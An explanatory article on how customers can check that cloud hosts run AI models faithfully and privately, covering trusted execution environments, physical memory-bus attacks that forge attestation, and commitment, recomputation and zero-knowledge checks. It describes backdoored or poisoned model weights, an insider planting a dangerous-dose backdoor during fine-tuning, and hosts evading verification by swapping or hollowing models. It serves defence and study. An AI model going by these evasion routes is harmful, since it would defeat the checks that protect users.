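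Apple built Private Cloud Compute to protect the user. The service began in 2024 and handles requests that are too demanding for the user's own device. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, but in June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's cloud, as it explained in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The new servers use Nvidia GPUs, Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines.

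An Apple device sends data only to software that Apple has approved with a digital signature. Under Apple's rules, the servers keep nothing after they answer, no administrator has special access to a running server, and an attacker can't single out a particular user. The design therefore protects users from Google and from Apple's staff, but users still rely on Apple to approve only honest software.

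Apple doesn't trust the TEE alone. Any component that could leak users' data must be attested using at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so a flaw in one company's chip shouldn't be enough to fake the attestation. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that outsiders can't contact, and frequently restarts the software that serves many users. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple and Google had not disclosed which of Google's regions were involved or how much capacity they had committed.

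Google sells similar components to other customers. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced confidential virtual machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and a free toolkit that encrypts prompts from the customer's application to the TEE. This protects the prompts from Google's administrators, but the customer still has to trust whoever wrote the serving software. For one of its services, Google also lets Intel check the attestation, which is an important improvement because otherwise Google would be checking evidence about its own systems.

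The new virtual machines use AMD processors with SEV, a family of protections with several versions. An operator should ask which version it is getting. The newest, SEV-SNP, defends against a host that reinstalls old, vulnerable firmware, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that earlier versions lacked this defence.

Nvidia makes the GPUs for both Apple's and Google's designs. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data constantly, so the links between them need protection too. Nvidia's Blackwell generation can encrypt these links for up to eight GPUs. According to VentureBeat, its newer Rubin system covers a whole rack, including 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and every connection between them.

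An operator can also hide prompts from a GPU that has no protection. Huang, Zhao and colleagues did this with a system called Talaria, which *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes. A confidential virtual machine turns the prompt into a table of numbers *E*, and the host's GPU has to multiply it by the weights *W*. The virtual machine adds a secret random mask *M*, sends the sum to the GPU, and removes the effect of the mask afterwards:

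(*E* + *M*)*W* − *MW* = *EW*

The virtual machine doesn't know *W*, so the GPU multiplies a set of basic masks by *W* in advance, and the virtual machine secretly combines the results to get *MW*. In tests, an attacker's accuracy at reconstructing the text fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%. But Talaria assumes that the host follows the protocol and only tries to read the data, so it doesn't prevent a host from using a cheaper model's weights and returning that model's answers.

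### What protection costs in speed

Confidential inference is slower because the machine has to encrypt everything that passes between processor and GPU. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives the company's own measurements for a large Qwen model on its Blackwell Ultra chips. The protected system produced 1.0% to 3.6% fewer tokens per second with prompts of 8,192 tokens, and 2.0% to 7.5% fewer with prompts of 1,024 tokens.

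Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, which is near the better end of these results. Its table omits the wait before the first token, which chatbot users notice most. But even a 7.5% loss of performance would be a minor drawback for a hospital. A host could reduce the loss further by using a TEE only to recheck a sample of its answers later.

### How attestation can certify a backdoor

Suppose the hospital gets its serving software from a small company, and attackers have broken into the company's build server. They make the server add a few lines to the next version that copy patients' questions to an outside address. The company doesn't notice and publishes the new version with its hash, and the hospital adds the hash to its list *A*.

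The cloud company then starts the software in a TEE. The processor measures the software and signs an accurate report. The measurement is on the hospital's list, so the key server releases the key, and the attackers' code runs with full access to the weights and the prompts. The TEE also hides this code from the host's security tools.

The malicious release in the October attack on LiteLLM would have passed this test, since the company's own pipeline built and signed it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this makes build servers especially attractive to attackers. They add that the problem exists even without a break-in if one party builds the software alone. For example, a hospital that runs another company's model can't tell from the measurement whether that company has added a way to read the hospital's data.

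Backdoors in weights pass just as easily if someone poisoned the model before its publisher calculated the hash.

Leaving old hashes in *A* is also dangerous. If the hospital stops using a version because of a security flaw but doesn't delete its hash, an attacker who controls the host can start that version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to get the weights. The hospital can prevent this by deleting the hash as soon as it stops using the version.

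The hospital can limit the damage from bad software by restricting where the virtual machine can send data. If the machine can reach only the key server and the hospital's application, the attackers' extra code can't simply send the questions to an outside address.

### Public logs and independent inspection

A public log of approved software makes it harder to use a secret version against a chosen victim. The log is append-only, so its owner can't change or delete old entries unnoticed. The customer's application sends a prompt only if the server's measurement is in the log. A host that wants to spy on one hospital therefore has to publish the hash of the spying software in the log.

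Logs of this kind usually store their entries in a tree of hashes. The log's owner hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs,

parent = hash(left, right)

and repeats this until one hash remains at the top. To prove that an entry is in the log, the owner supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from the entry to the top, and the application recalculates the top hash. A log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* of these hashes, so 20 are enough for a million entries. Outsiders also have to compare the top hashes they receive, because a dishonest owner could show the hospital a different log from everyone else's.

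Hashes alone don't reveal what the software does, so someone has to examine the programs. Apple has promised to publish all the programs that run on Private Cloud Compute and to give researchers tools and access to live servers in a special research mode. It also pays for reports of flaws. With Google, it developed open-source software for the machines that host the service. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says this software will allow independent inspection. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service, so that nobody can secretly add one with altered hardware.

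Source code is much easier to examine than a finished program, but inspectors need to know that the two match. Reproducible builds are the best way to show this. Where they aren't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source code, or having an independent group build the program.

Inspection can still fail, as it did when part of the XZ Utils backdoor sat unnoticed in a public repository. A small inference provider may publish everything and attract no inspectors, whereas Apple can count on many. But even an unread log discourages an attacker who needs secrecy, and after an incident investigators can use it to see which versions the host was approved to run.

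### Reading secrets from the memory bus

All these checks work only if nobody can forge the hardware's signature. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could forge the signature with cheap equipment.

A server's memory chips sit outside the processor, and data travels between them along a set of wires called the memory bus. An *interposer* is a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot to watch or alter this traffic. The processor encrypts the data first, but in a simplified way. Intel's earlier design for personal computers could protect 512 megabytes of memory. To extend this to about a terabyte, Intel gave up some guarantees, and the same data at the same address now always produces the same encrypted text:

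*c* = Enc(*k*, address, data)

where *k* is the processor's secret key. An attacker can't decrypt *c* but can see when it repeats.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* how this exposes the keys that sign attestation reports. The attacker already controls the server's operating system, and uses it to place the signing program's memory on the module with the interposer. To make a signature, the program fills a table with 2ʷ values, then uses each group of *w* bits in the secret signing key to look up an entry. The attacker recognises the encrypted entry, which reveals those *w* bits. The researchers recovered the whole key from a single signature.

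An attacker with the stolen key can sign a report for any software on any machine. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report that contained meaningless measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Chuang and colleagues also presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own, which let them run a chatbot interface without any TEE while it appeared fully protected.

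An attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home, and pretend to be a protected host without entering the host's data centre. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend that customers accept reports only from particular chips they know are in secure buildings, or require proof of the machine's location.

The table compares TEE.fail with three related attacks. DDR5 is the newer type of memory, and DDR4 is the one before it.

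| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Watches for repeated encrypted text | Steals Intel attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses | Reads and changes protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches for repeated encrypted text | Steals Intel attestation keys |
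| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Makes the memory discard new data | Forges an Intel measurement |

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that forges a report without stealing a key. An interposer causes an error when the processor writes to memory, then blocks the warning. The memory module ignores the write, so the processor later reads the old data. The old data still decrypts correctly because the encryption doesn't record when data was written.

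The attacker starts a virtual machine that contains a backdoor and uses the discarded writes to gain control of its memory tables. They can then replace the virtual machine's measurement with that of a trusted program, and Intel's firmware puts the false measurement in a valid report. The forgery works in both TDX's default mode and its stronger mode, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could read other customers' virtual machines only in the default mode. The attacker must control the host's software and needs one brief visit to install the interposer.

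### Why a suspect host is the hardest case

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix these physical attacks. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never designed to stop them, as it had stated in 2021. It added that the stronger mode on newer chips gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and that customers should understand how well a host physically protects its machines. Its statement on TEE.fail (2025) kept to this position. AMD also considers TEE.fail outside the guarantees of SEV-SNP, and said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't change the encryption in existing processors, so an update could not easily solve the problem.

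The makers have a fair point, since they published these limits in advance and large data centres do have guards and cameras. But the guards work for the host, which can open its own servers whenever it likes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. Customers pay for this separation because they don't want to trust the company that runs the chip.

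How much a TEE helps therefore depends on whom the operator suspects:

| Suspect | Physical access | Protection from a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor from outside | None | Good, if the host has installed the latest fixes |
| A cloud administrator | Usually none | Good, with the same condition |
| A technician or contractor at the rack | Brief | Weak; an attack like DDRop needs one visit |
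| The host's management, or a government that can give it orders | Unlimited | Weak |

Microsoft told the Assemblée nationale that it can't hand over data while the data is inside a TEE. This is probably true if Microsoft uses only its ordinary tools, but it might not be if the company were ordered to attack its own servers.

A TEE still helps against a dishonest host because it makes spying harder to do and to hide. On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy prompts with a few commands. To copy them from thousands of protected servers, a host might need to put interposers in many of them, and enough of its staff would know that one might tell somebody. A key stolen from one machine makes this easier, because the host can use it to forge proofs for many unprotected machines. Checking the proofs against a list of approved chips would expose the unprotected machines, but not a listed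 machine that the host itself has tampered with.

### Attacks through software and late patches

Some attacks require no physical access, so a remote intruder who has taken over the host's software could use them. The hardware makers' guarantees cover these attacks, and the makers can sometimes fix the flaws that allow them.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. When the machine starts, a small security processor prepares a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The attacker changes the routes inside the chip so that the security processor accesses a device the attacker controls instead of the real memory. The processor's checks all pass, but the real table is never set up. The hypervisor can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports.

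The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers a second attack that the host can carry out in software. *SKYFALL* explains that AMD processors use short hashes of memory addresses to find recently used data quickly. Two addresses can share a hash, and an attacker can use such a pair to recover data a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor.

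Attestation helps with such flaws by showing which firmware a machine has, so a customer can refuse a machine that lacks the latest fixes. AMD makes the firmware version hard to fake by having each chip use a secret, called the root seed, to derive a different signing key for each version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed that software alone could extract this seed from AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, known as Milan. Anyone with the seed can calculate the key for a version that the chip isn't running, so a vulnerable machine can pass as a fully updated one. An operator's safest course is to reject attestation reports from Milan processors.

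Customers can also delay fixes. In November 2026 Google warned about three flaws in AMD's Turin processors, which Google uses in its new confidential virtual machines. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers had to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines. An operator that put this off to keep its chatbot running would stay exposed. The flaws leak data between programs within one virtual machine, so they matter most to an operator that serves several clients from the same machine.

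The connection between the customer and the TEE is another weakness. A protocol called attested TLS combines an encrypted connection with an attestation report. In July 2026, research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker can silently redirect the connection, so the customer checks a genuine server but encrypts data for a compromised one. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

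The redirection works because the report identifies the software but not the particular machine at the other end. Google's toolkit for encrypting prompts also uses an attested TLS connection, so an operator that relies on it should ask Google how the toolkit prevents redirection.

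## How commitments, recomputation and cryptographic proofs check a host's work

A host can also give its customers evidence without running the whole model inside protected hardware. It does the work on ordinary chips, keeps a record, and lets someone else test the record afterwards. Most such methods follow the same steps:

1. Before it serves anyone, the host publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short cryptographic fingerprint that binds the host to them without revealing them.
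2. While it processes a request, it saves some of the model's intermediate results and sends out a commitment to those too.
3. Only then does the checker choose which parts to examine, usually at random.
4. The host produces those parts. The checker confirms that they match the commitments and repeats the calculations that connect them.

If the host knew in advance which parts the checker would choose, it could do only those parts honestly. Once it has sent the commitment, it can't change a saved number without the checker noticing.

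A hash can serve as a commitment. If the data is easy to guess, such as a short prompt, the host adds a long random number before hashing so that nobody can confirm a guess. To commit to millions of numbers, the host can arrange them in a tree of hashes like the one in a public software log, then reveal one number and prove that it was in the tree.

### Why honest machines get different numbers

Comparing hashes isn't enough for step 4, because honest machines add numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 therefore rounds back down to 256, and the order of addition changes the result:

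(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) explain in *TOPLOC* that most errors in bfloat16 arise when numbers cancel out, which can leave exactly zero on one machine and a small remainder on another. Large values are much more stable.

A checker therefore uses hashes to confirm that the host hasn't changed its saved numbers, and a tolerance to judge whether they are right. If *y* is the host's saved result and *ŷ* is the checker's own, the checker accepts when

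‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ ≤ *τ*

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares. The tolerance *τ* has to be large enough for honest rounding errors, which means that a dishonest change of the same size also passes.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They looked for the smallest changes to a model's intermediate results that would alter its output. In bfloat16, many of these changes were about as small as ordinary rounding errors, so no value of *τ* could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the attacks were easy to distinguish from them.

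A host would rarely have time to calculate such a change before answering a customer. But this is only a practical obstacle, and Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check answers. Tampering with weights during training was easier to detect because, even in bfloat16, it required changes far larger than the rounding errors.

A tolerance can also be too strict. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving the answers of hosted models, Song (2026) tested honest models with a default setting of the PyTorch software library. Some results had errors up to 39 times the permitted limit. A host would have to change that setting, or its customers would have to accept a looser check.

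### Replaying parts of a fine-tuning run

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a closed model and then run it. If the hospital did this, it would supply the examples and the training settings but never see the weights.

Each layer of a model passes its results to the next. Training proceeds in steps, each of which processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights. AFTUNE treats a training run as a grid of layers and steps, and divides that grid into blocks. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and training it on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. If each block covers four layers and eight steps, the run has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

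The provider saves numbers only at the edges of each block: the results that enter and leave the block's layers, the corrections that flow back through them during training, and the weights at the block's first and last steps. It sends the hospital hashes of these numbers. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the provider can't claim one value as the output of a block and a different value as the input of the next.

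After training, the hospital chooses some blocks to check. A TEE on the provider's side loads each one, compares the hashes, repeats the calculations and reports only whether they agree, so the weights stay hidden from the hospital. The TEE in the experiments had 16 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the larger models but enough for one block at a time.

The hashes are useful even though the provider calculates them itself, because each block's inputs are another block's outputs, and the chain ends at two things the provider can't adjust later. These are the original model, whose hash the provider must publish before it signs the contract, and the hospital's own set of examples.

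The table gives the measured costs for different block sizes.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fine-tuning time | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Storage per 2,048 training examples | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Time to check one training block | 21–76 seconds | 30–122 seconds |
| Extra time per answer | 4–14% | 7–15% |
| Storage per answer | 0.8–3.8 MB | 0.9–3.2 MB |
| Time to check an answer | 6–13 seconds | 18–27 seconds |

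The extra time is modest, but storage could become a problem. At 146 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, a run with 100,000 examples would need about 7 terabytes. The fine-tuning figures are also for a simple training method. With AdamW, which is more common, the extra time for Llama rose from 21% to 33%. The tests used the bfloat16 number format by default, so answers in the safer 32-bit format would probably add more overhead.

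### An employee who poisons the data and deletes it

Jin and colleagues consider a malicious employee at the provider who adds poisoned examples before training and removes them afterwards. In the hospital's case, the employee might plant a backdoor that makes the model recommend a dangerous dose. An auditor who inspected the dataset a week later would find only the hospital's own examples.

If the employee lets AFTUNE record the poisoned batches, the hashes won't match those the hospital calculated from its own examples. If the employee makes it record clean batches instead, the saved results won't match what the TEE gets when it trains on those batches. Deleting the poisoned examples doesn't help the employee, because the hospital already has the hashes.

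The hospital still has to check at least one affected block. Poisoned examples enter at the first layer, so it can concentrate on the blocks there. Jin and colleagues take the example of an earlier backdoor that used 1,401 poisoned examples. In batches of 16, with four steps to a block, these affect at least 22 input blocks. If the hospital checks a random tenth of the input blocks, it has a chance of about

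1 − 0.9²² = 90%

of catching the employee. Choosing the right blocks makes a large difference. When a tenth of the examples in a small run were poisoned, a random 20% of all blocks revealed it only 36% of the time. A sample half as large, taken only from input blocks, revealed it 98% of the time.

### What a random sample misses

An insider who knows about the checks would try to affect fewer blocks. For example, they could edit some weights once, between two training steps, and run the rest of the training correctly, so that only the blocks containing the edit would fail. When an attacker changed a tenth of the weights this way, AFTUNE had only a 50% chance of detecting it if the customer checked half of all blocks.

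In a training run with 10,000 blocks, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding a single altered block, and the customer would have to check 9,500 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling works far better against a provider that skips a quarter of the training to save money, because a quarter of the blocks are then wrong and 11 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

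Jin and colleagues argue that random checks also deter cheating, because the provider can't know which blocks the customer will check and would permanently lose its customers' trust if caught. This argument works well for companies but applies less to a spy or a disgruntled employee, who may not care about the provider's reputation.

A cautious customer could replay every block. At 48 seconds per block, 10,000 blocks would take one TEE about five and a half days, but 50 TEEs could finish in under three hours. The customer should also wait until training has finished, because a provider that sees when the TEE is active could learn which blocks the customer tends to choose. Even a complete check relies on a TEE that the provider may be able to attack physically.

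### Checking answers with a copy of the weights

If the developer has published the weights, a checker can repeat the work without a TEE. TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, lets the checker do this with little computation. Every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer. The method uses the largest values because rounding hardly affects them.

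The host doesn't have to send the position of each value. Exactly one polynomial with 128 coefficients passes through 128 points, so the host can send the coefficients and let the checker recover the values. At two bytes per coefficient, plus two for a number that the calculation needs, the record takes up

128 × 2 + 2 = 258 bytes

while the full output of that layer for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take up about 262,000 bytes.

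The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This is faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. According to *DiFR* (2025), a later paper on similar checks, a machine often processes three to five times as many tokens per second this way. In tests on three models with up to about 10 billion weights, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or number format and never flagged an honest host.

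But TOPLOC checks how the promised model responds to a text, not whether that model wrote it. A host could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the promised model over it once to collect genuine values, which Song calls "laundering".

One of the two methods in DiFR makes laundering much harder. The host and the checker agree on the *seed*, the starting number for the model's random token choices. The checker can then work out each token the promised model should have chosen. An honest host's tokens will differ only occasionally, when two options were almost tied. DiFR's other method compares compressed activations, much as TOPLOC does. Song reports that DiFR can distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly.

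Both TOPLOC and DiFR require the host to keep records or use an agreed seed. The checker needs the weights and the full prompt, so a customer of a closed model can't use either method. They suit an operator that rents capacity for an open model and can afford to rerun a sample of its own requests elsewhere.

### One random path through the model

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a check for customers who have only a commitment to the weights. It uses the fact that each neuron's value depends on the values in the layer before it:

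*aⱼ* = *φ*(Σ *wᵢⱼaᵢ*)

where *aᵢ* are the earlier values, *wᵢⱼ* are the weights and *φ* is a fixed function. The host commits to all the values. The customer picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the host reveals its value along with the inputs and weights behind it. The customer checks the formula, picks one of those inputs at random, and repeats this layer by layer back to the prompt.

For Llama-2-7B, the host needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its results, and the customer needed 12 milliseconds to check a path. On the same computer, a full cryptographic proof with zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The new proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also reveals some of the weights, which the developer of a closed model may not accept.

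In exchange for this speed, the method gives a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call *other-model soundness*. It covers a host that runs a different model, gets substantially different output, and commits to the values that this other model actually produced. The evidence for it is experimental. The researchers compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version, whose weights differ by only about 5% on average, and found measurable differences along every path they tested.

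*Full soundness* would also cover a host that makes up values however it likes. For example, the host could start with the promised model's genuine values and alter a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered one. The customer would need about 12,000 independent paths for a 95% chance of finding it, and at 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total roughly 40 gigabytes.

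Forging a convincing set of values is still difficult. In one experiment, Anchuri and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for false values that would fit Llama's weights, then tested about 3.5 million paths. None came close to passing. Someone may still find a better attack, and the researchers leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. The method is therefore promising for catching a host that saves money by running a cheaper model, but less suitable for catching an attacker who changes one command in a coding assistant's answer.

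Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method for a customer who pays two hosts to do the same work and trusts that at least one is honest. If the answers differ, the customer compares the hosts' records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a calculation with a million steps, the customer finds the first disputed step in about 20 rounds and has to check only that step.

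### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing anything else about them. The proof covers every step of the calculation, so verification fails if the host changes even a single neuron.

A simple test shows how someone can check a large calculation without repeating it. Suppose a host claims that multiplying the matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

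*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This test takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong *C* almost always fails it, wherever the error is. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate tests of this kind and add random masks to hide the weights.

A cryptographic proof takes little computation to check but an enormous amount for the host to produce. Song reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds on a data-centre GPU to prove a result from a model with 13 billion weights. FlashProve, a more efficient system from 2026, can prove results from a model with 400 billion weights, but it needs about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary host needs to process the same text.

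Most of these systems also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the one the host runs, because they replace the usual rounded decimals with whole numbers. Song gives the example of SLP, which checks a sample of blocks in a 70-billion-weight model. The whole-number version of that model chose the same token as the original only about 85% of the time. An honest host may therefore be unable to prove that its model produced the answer it gave.

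FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, avoids this by proving the ordinary calculation to within a tolerance for each operation. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens. After each answer, it commits to the intermediate results and proves in zero knowledge that a random sample of them is correct.

The host works out the sample from its own commitment, so it could keep making new commitments until the sample happened to miss the faults. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it in at least one attempt is at most

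2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

which is less than one in a trillion. FlashProve-Next makes 105 checks on each of three things: the processing of the prompt, the processing of the answer, and the choice of tokens.

This guarantee applies only when at least half of one of the three is wrong. Song warns that by default a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to an answer, so it wouldn't reliably protect a programmer from a host that rewrites one command.

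The tolerance leaves another gap with long prompts. Some earlier tokens have little effect on the model's output, so a host can skip them without changing the result much. With about 32,000 tokens, Song found that a host could in principle avoid 55% of the computation without exceeding the tolerance, or 37% with an extra check. These are upper limits, because the test assumed the host already knew which tokens it could skip.

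FlashProve-Next rejected all 13 attacks in one set of tests, including a compressed model, skipped layers and altered hidden instructions. But with 153 checks and a random number from outside the host, proving one answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 570 seconds, about 100 times as long as generating it. The largest model for which Song proved a complete answer had 4 billion weights, and that proof used only six checks. Song suggests that hosts commit to every answer but prove only about 1% of them, which would make the extra computing roughly equal to the computing needed to serve the answers.

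The table compares the methods. All of them also require the host's cooperation.

| Method | What a successful check shows | What else it requires | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | The sampled blocks of training or inference are correct | A TEE on the provider's side | 11–36% more training time and 4–15% more time per answer, on language models with up to 14 billion weights |
| TOPLOC | The host ran the promised model over this text | A checker with the weights and the prompt | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and one fast pass, on models with up to about 10 billion weights |
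| DiFR | The tokens or activations fit the promised model | A checker with the weights and the prompt, and for the token method an agreed seed | One fast pass |
| Lightweight proofs | The host did not run a substantially different model | A trusted commitment to the weights | Milliseconds and 3.4 MB per path, on a model with 7 billion weights |
| FlashProve-Next | Less than a set share of the computation and tokens is wrong | A trusted commitment to the weights | About 100 times the normal time with 0.6 billion weights; a reduced test with 4 billion |
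| Full zero-knowledge proofs | Every step is correct for a whole-number version of the model | A trusted commitment to the weights | About 72 times the normal GPU time with 400 billion weights |

### Why customers can't adopt these protections alone

A customer can't produce a commitment to weights it has never seen or make a host save its intermediate results, so checks that rely on either need the host's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten cryptographic and hardware protections against the provider, and all ten also need the provider's cooperation.

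Two of the ten are zkLLM and GPUs with confidential computing. The other eight let a customer send an encrypted or divided prompt that the provider can process without reading. Researchers have demonstrated only two of these eight on models with at least 7 billion weights. One of those two, PUMA, needs about five minutes per token, so a 500-token answer would take almost two days.

Customers also depend on the host when they check a bill for hidden reasoning. The CoIn system has the host build a hash tree from fingerprints of the reasoning tokens, which lets a customer check how many there were. CoIn also looks for made-up reasoning that has little to do with the question, and in tests it detected up to 94.7% of cheating. But Zhou and colleagues note that it can't confirm whether the promised model generated the tokens.

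Customers can use six of the review's 20 defences against providers on their own. Five alter or remove sensitive parts of the prompt before the customer sends it, and the sixth is the statistical test that Gao and colleagues used on Llama endpoints. An operator that wants stronger evidence has to choose a host that offers it or be a large enough customer to demand it. Aggregators are in a better position because they could make commitments a condition of listing a provider.

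### A valid proof from a backdoored model

None of these methods shows that the committed model is safe. If someone poisoned an open model before its developer published it, a host can commit to the poisoned weights and run them faithfully. If the model then gives a dangerous answer, the proof is still valid, because it shows only that the committed weights produced that answer.

Anchuri and colleagues assume the developer trained the model correctly. AFTUNE can check fine-tuning, but it takes the original model as given. Jin and colleagues point out that the provider commits to this model before signing a contract, so it can't tailor an attack to a particular customer. That makes a backdoor aimed at one hospital less likely, but not one aimed at hospitals in general. AFTUNE also can't detect poisoned examples that were already in the hospital's data when the hospital hashed it.

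A dishonest host could commit to the wrong model from the start. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a model has the advertised number of weights but many are zero or follow a simple pattern, so it costs much less to run. The proofs are still valid because they refer to the hollow model. Someone the customer trusts therefore has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the promised model. For an open model, an auditor can compare the commitment with the published file. For a closed model, the developer has to vouch for it or let an auditor see the weights.

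A confirmed commitment would make backdoor scans more useful. An auditor who scans a model can attach the result to the commitment instead of the model's name, which the provider can reuse for other weights. If the host later proves that an answer came from the committed weights, the customer knows that the scan applies to those weights, though it may have missed a backdoor.
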